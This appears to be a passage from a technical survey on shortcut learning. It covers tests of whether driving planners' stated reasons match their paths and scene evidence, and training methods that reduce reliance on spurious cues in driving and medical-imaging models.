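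Yu and colleagues checked 150 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5 by hand. They rejected the reasoning in 50 of them, usually because it mentioned something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. In 26 of the other 100, the path did not match the stated manoeuvre. That is a better result than the left-or-right test suggests, but these outputs include easier manoeuvres such as staying in lane.

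A mismatch between a path and its stated reason can be a useful warning. Among those 100 outputs, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). The numbers are small, and the researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the rates don't describe ordinary driving. A monitor that checks for mismatches would miss unsafe paths that match their stated reasons.

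### Removing the stated cause

Editing the text only tests whether the path depends on the words. To test whether the words depend on the scene, Manalu and colleagues removed the object named as the reason in a model's output. A detector located the object from the model's description, and other software outlined and tracked it through the frames of every camera that showed it. People checked and corrected the outlines. The image-editing model ObjectClear then erased the object, its shadow and its reflections.

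The researchers picked ObjectClear after five people rated samples from three editing methods. It scored 4.61 out of 5 on average, and the others scored 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

When the models ran again on the edited images, none of them still cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the reasoning responds to what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such cases but don't report how often they occur. They also did not erase an unrelated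 object of similar size as a control, so a change in the path could partly be a response to the editing.

A planner may rely on the right evidence but give the wrong explanation. Suppose a car slows down at a crossing with a red light and a pedestrian, and the planner's explanation cites the light. If erasing the light changes nothing and erasing the pedestrian makes the car drive on, the planner relied on a relevant feature, the pedestrian, and its explanation was wrong. An explanation can also be accurate when the planner relies on a shortcut, for example if the planner slows for zebra stripes and its explanation cites them.

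### Training for consistency

Developers can reward a planner for writing reasons that fit its path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first checked whether better planning brings better reasoning by itself. They compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

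They then trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to judge whether each step in a planner's output fits the others. It checks five pairs:

- the images and the description of the scene
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

During training, a planner earned a higher reward for accurate paths and for pairs that Pinocchio judged consistent.

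On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country not included in the training data, 61.4% of this planner's outputs were consistent in all five respects, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one whose reasoning another AI model had compared with an expert's. This planner's path error was about 4% higher than that of the planner trained only for accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded these results and had also labelled Pinocchio's training data, so part of the gain could come from learning to match Gemini's judgments. In a check on 100 outputs, though, Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

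Foutter and colleagues also tested how the planners respond to rare dangers by painting hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The new planner's reasoning and path were both appropriate in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency is weaker than faithfulness. A planner could generate reasoning that fits both the scene and the path without using that reasoning to compute the path. Manalu and colleagues edited their planner's reasoning, and doing the same with the newly trained planner would show whether training had made its path depend more on the reasoning.

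## Whether training can produce causally relevant features

Rewarding a planner for giving reasons that fit its path does not control which evidence the path depends on. Other training methods for planners and medical classifiers try to control this directly. They all require something that ordinary training lacks, such as a record of which hospital each image came from or a way to edit a cue without changing the disease.

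### Features that work in every environment

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares data from several environments, such as hospitals or years. It treats a network as two parts. One part, Φ, turns an image into features, and the other, w, turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

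minimise Σ_e R_e(w, Φ),

on condition that in every environment no other w would give a lower loss with the same Φ. Checking this condition exactly is impractical for a large network, so developers usually add a penalty to the loss instead:

minimise Σ_e [R_e + λ × (dR_e/ds)²].

Here s is a number that multiplies all the network's scores, and the penalty uses the slope at s = 1. If scaling the scores up or down would fit one environment better, the slope for that environment is not zero and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

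According to Müller and Berens, IRM assumes that the causal mechanism stays the same across environments while the shortcut's correlation varies. In diagnosis, whether this holds can depend on what counts as an environment. If a developer treats the two invented hospitals as the environments, the lung shadow fails the condition of staying the same, because it means a 67% chance of pneumonia at A and 14% at B. The marker meets that condition, because A's marker appears only at A, where 40% is the right prediction, and B's appears only at B.

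Now suppose the environments are the periods before and after the inpatient wards moved from A to B, each with films from both hospitals. Of the films with A's marker, 40% are positive in the first period and 5% in the second, so the method rejects the marker. Of the films with the shadow, 47% are positive in both periods, so the method keeps the shadow. Whether the method keeps the marker therefore depends on how the environments are chosen.

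*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) dampened the early enthusiasm for IRM. It showed that even in a simple linear model, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than dimensions of shortcut features. An X-ray can contain many traces of the machine that took it, and few developers have data from that many hospitals. For nonlinear models, the paper showed that a predictor can nearly satisfy the IRM condition on the training data and still behave like a model trained in the ordinary way when the environment is different enough.

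*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) compared IRM and other methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. With all methods tuned equally carefully, none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. The benchmarks may have understated IRM's value by containing few changes that make a shortcut harmful, but Nastl and Hardt's tests, described earlier, showed no advantage either.

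IRM is still in use. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 80 studies, treats it as one of the main ways to transfer a model from one hospital to another. But *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a proof that two different causal models can produce identical training data yet imply different stable features. No training method can distinguish between them without further information.

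### Rebalancing the data

One kind of further information is a record of the shortcut, which *rebalancing* uses to change the training data until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In the invented example, hospital A supplies 400 films with pneumonia and 600 without, and hospital B supplies 50 with and 950 without. If the developer repeats films until each of these four groups has 950, half the films with each hospital's marker show pneumonia, so reading the marker no longer lowers the loss.

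Balancing by hospital also deals with traces nobody can see, as long as they depend only on the hospital, but it doesn't help with differences between departments in the same hospital. The 50 pneumonia films from hospital B now appear 19 times each, so a network may memorise them. Its scores also reflect training data in which half the patients have pneumonia, so each hospital has to correct them for its own rate.

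### Separating the disease from the shortcut

*Disentangling* leaves the data alone and divides the network's features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the shortcut. Training minimises

½ × (loss for disease + loss for shortcut) + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. For the invented hospitals, z₂ would have to identify the marker, and the penalty would discourage z₁ from carrying the same information. One choice for D is *distance correlation*, which is zero only if the two parts are independent. Another is mutual information, which a second network has to estimate. An *adversarial* method instead trains a classifier to recognise the shortcut from the features, and trains the features to defeat it.

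Müller and Berens compared these methods on two medical tasks. In the first, a network had to detect effusion on chest X-rays, and the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. In the second, it had to detect drusen, deposits under the retina, and an artificial image filter matched the diagnosis equally often. The table gives AUCs on balanced test images, where the shortcut (sex or filter) was unrelated to the disease, and on test images where its link with the disease was reversed.

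| Training method | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, reversed | Retina, balanced | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

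Every method, including ordinary training, scored 0.98 or 0.99 on retinal images without the filter. A developer who tested only on those images would have seen no reason to replace ordinary training with another method.

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with distance correlation gave the most consistent results. On the X-rays, however, the combination beat rebalancing alone by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. Distance correlation alone barely helped on the X-rays, probably because its penalty conflicts with the data. If sex and effusion go together in 95% of the images, features that describe both correctly cannot be independent. Rebalancing removes that conflict. The mutual-information method did well without rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 for the combination.

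The methods also differed in how much information about sex they left in the disease features. A simple classifier could recognise sex from these features with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combination. Rebalancing alone detected effusion almost as well as the combination, so most of the information about sex that it left in the features apparently did little harm.

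### Several shortcuts at once

Rebalancing gets harder as the number of shortcuts grows. A binary disease label and two binary shortcuts make 8 groups, while ten such shortcuts make 2,048, many of them probably empty. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the mutual-information method to separate one task from several shortcuts. In the first experiment, a network classified people as younger than 51 or older than 57 from brain MRI. Age was strongly correlated in the training data with both sex and the study that supplied the scan.

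| Training method | Same correlations as in training | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Method for a single shortcut | 74.4% | 58.9% | 45.7% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

MIMM-X was the most stable, but rebalancing was more accurate unless the correlations reversed. In a hospital where sex and age are unrelated, rebalancing would be almost 5 points more accurate. However, it required a training set more than three times as large. On chest X-rays with two shortcuts, the two methods were practically equal, at 70.4% and 70.3% with the correlations reversed, while ordinary training got 42.6%. MIMM-X is also sensitive to how its losses are weighted during training. When the weights were not adjusted automatically, its accuracy on brain scans with the correlations reversed was only 33.2%.

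Age was the target in the brain experiment and a shortcut in the X-ray experiment. The method separates whatever the developer names, so it cannot correct the developer's mistakes about which features are relevant. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that the developer must specify the shortcuts in advance, and they tested no more than three at once.

### Adjusting for the driving context

In driving, the misleading influence is often a context that nobody has labelled. *Backdoor adjustment* estimates the effect of an intervention from recordings alone, provided the context is known. If S is something in the scene, Y is the driver's response and c is a context that influences both, then

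P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, c) × P(c).

Suppose 30% of recorded frames show city streets and 70% show main roads. Drivers slow down in 50% of city frames and 10% of main-road frames, whether or not there is a parked van. But vans are in view in 80% of city frames and only 10% of main-road frames. In the raw data, drivers slow down in 41% of frames with a van and 13% of those without one. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 22% with or without a van, so the van has no effect. This works only if c accounts for all the common causes of S and Y and is not an effect of S.

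Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, apply this idea to a small version of the planner VAD without labelled contexts. They first run a trained VAD over its training data and collect its internal representations of objects, map elements and moving road users. A clustering program groups these representations, and the centres of the groups, called *prototypes*, stand in for the contexts. The researchers use 10 prototypes for objects, 3 for the map and 6 for motion. They then train a new planner with added modules that compute

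new features = old features − gate × part predictable from the prototypes,

where the gate is a learned number that controls how much to subtract. A similar module adjusts the scores that classify objects and map elements.

In open-loop tests on nuScenes, the average path error fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. When the researchers set the car's speed input to zero, the error rose to 4.80 metres, compared with 6.94 for the original planner. The new planner therefore depended less on the speed input than the original did, but still depended on it heavily. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, which was not used for training, the driving score rose from 42.7 to 49.8 and the share of routes completed successfully from 14% to 19%.

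These improvements are real, but the prototypes are probably not the confounders. Tang and colleagues chose 10 object prototypes because the dataset has 10 kinds of object, so a prototype might represent little more than "pedestrian", which is evidence a planner needs. The prototypes also come from a planner that may already rely on shortcuts, and they cannot include a hazard that its cameras never captured.

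The modules also weight prototypes by how well they match the current scene, whereas the backdoor adjustment formula weights each context by how common it is overall. The planner trains on VAD's original loss, which does not directly reward the gate for subtracting a shortcut that helps predict the recorded path. Tang and colleagues describe the method as an approximation and do not claim to have proved that it identifies causal effects. Running it with random vectors in place of the prototypes would help show whether the gains come from modelling context or just from the extra layers.

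### Changing what the planner learns to copy

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* changes the target of training instead. It attributes causal confusion largely to noise in the expert's path, such as drifting within a lane for no reason visible in the scene. Its planner learns from three signals based on what the perception part of the network detects:

- It chooses between the current lane and its neighbours, with the expert's path determining the right answer.
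- It aims for the centre of the chosen lane wherever the expert's path was close to it.
- It receives a penalty if its path overlaps the predicted position of another road user.

The researchers added these signals one at a time and measured success in merging and overtaking on Bench2Drive.

| Training signals | Average success | Open-loop path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.9% | 0.87 m |
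| With lane centres | 25.4% | 0.78 m |
| With lane choice as well | 34.1% | 0.75 m |
| With collision penalty as well | 54.2% | 0.77 m |
| All three, without the imitation loss | 33.4% | 2.89 m |

Dropping the imitation loss more than tripled the path error, but the planner trained without it succeeded twice as often as the one trained only to imitate. On the whole benchmark, the full method scored 78.1 and succeeded on 48.6% of routes. CausalVAD scored 49.8 and succeeded on 19%, but unlike the full method, it had not trained on Bench2Drive data. The full method drove much less smoothly than VAD, with a comfort score of 12 against 46.

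The gains show that explicitly teaching a planner about lanes and collisions helps, but finding out whether it still uses shortcuts would take a test such as deleting irrelevant road users. None of the three signals directly prevents a planner from inferring its next action from its own speed. The method also depends on accurate perception, since an undetected cyclist produces no collision penalty.

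### Finding a shortcut and correcting it

The methods for medical images described so far start with a known shortcut, but Reveal2Revise, the procedure that Pahde and colleagues extended, first searches for one. Its four steps are to find a suspicious cue, represent it inside the network, correct the network and test it again. The first step uses the heat-map and activation methods described earlier to find cues, and an expert decides whether each one is a shortcut.

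For the second step, the researchers use a few affected images to find the cue's concept direction, as TCAV does. They rank all the other images along this direction, and an expert checks those near the top for cases nobody had labelled. The researchers then use the corrected labels to find a better direction and repeat the process.

Developers can correct the network by retraining it with a penalty on how much its score changes along that direction. They can also leave the weights unchanged and remove that part of the activations whenever the network runs. A *reactive* version does this only for images that seem to contain the cue.

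Pahde and colleagues tested the corrections on planted shortcuts. All of them improved accuracy on images where the shortcut misled the network, but often did not fully restore it. After the reactive correction, a skin-cancer network correctly classified 87% of clean images but only 60% of images with an added dark circle like the edge of a microscope's view. When the shortcut was a timestamp on pictures of the digestive tract, the figures were 97% and 92%.

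A correction that suppresses a shortcut can also weaken a sign of disease if the network represents both with the same direction. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". In melanoma detection, for instance, a network may represent suspicious colour patterns together with normal variation in skin tone.

### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Researchers usually retest a corrected network for the same cue that the correction targeted. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that passing this test doesn't show that the network now uses meaningful features, and that the network may have switched to a shortcut nobody has identified.

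Alavi measured this problem with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of training images, and a watermark matched it in 90%. Training on copies with randomly swapped backgrounds made the network ignore the background, but lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the influence of the watermark instead of the background lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading.

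Training a network to ignore the background can make it misclassify an image that has a misleading watermark. Suppose the bird adds 3 points to the score for the right answer, the background adds 2, and the watermark subtracts 4. The total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the network answers correctly. If it ignores the background, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and it answers wrongly. The network relies on the watermark no more than before, but the background no longer helps to offset it.

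Removing only some shortcuts still helped in the bird experiment. Handling the background raised accuracy in the worst group of images from 66.5% to 93.4%, and handling both cues raised it to 98.2%. In Alavi's linear model, removing more shortcuts never makes the worst case worse, and removing some is enough if the real evidence outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. But a developer cannot check that condition for shortcuts that nobody has found. In another test, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts. After training removed the influence of four of them, accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

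The edits can introduce errors. When 5% of the training images had a bird of the wrong type pasted in under the old label, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% for the network that had learned to ignore only the background. This is a serious concern in medicine, where an automatic edit meant to remove a scanner trace could also remove a faint sign of disease. Alavi recommends that people check a sample of the edits before training, but they would not notice the loss of a sign they cannot see.
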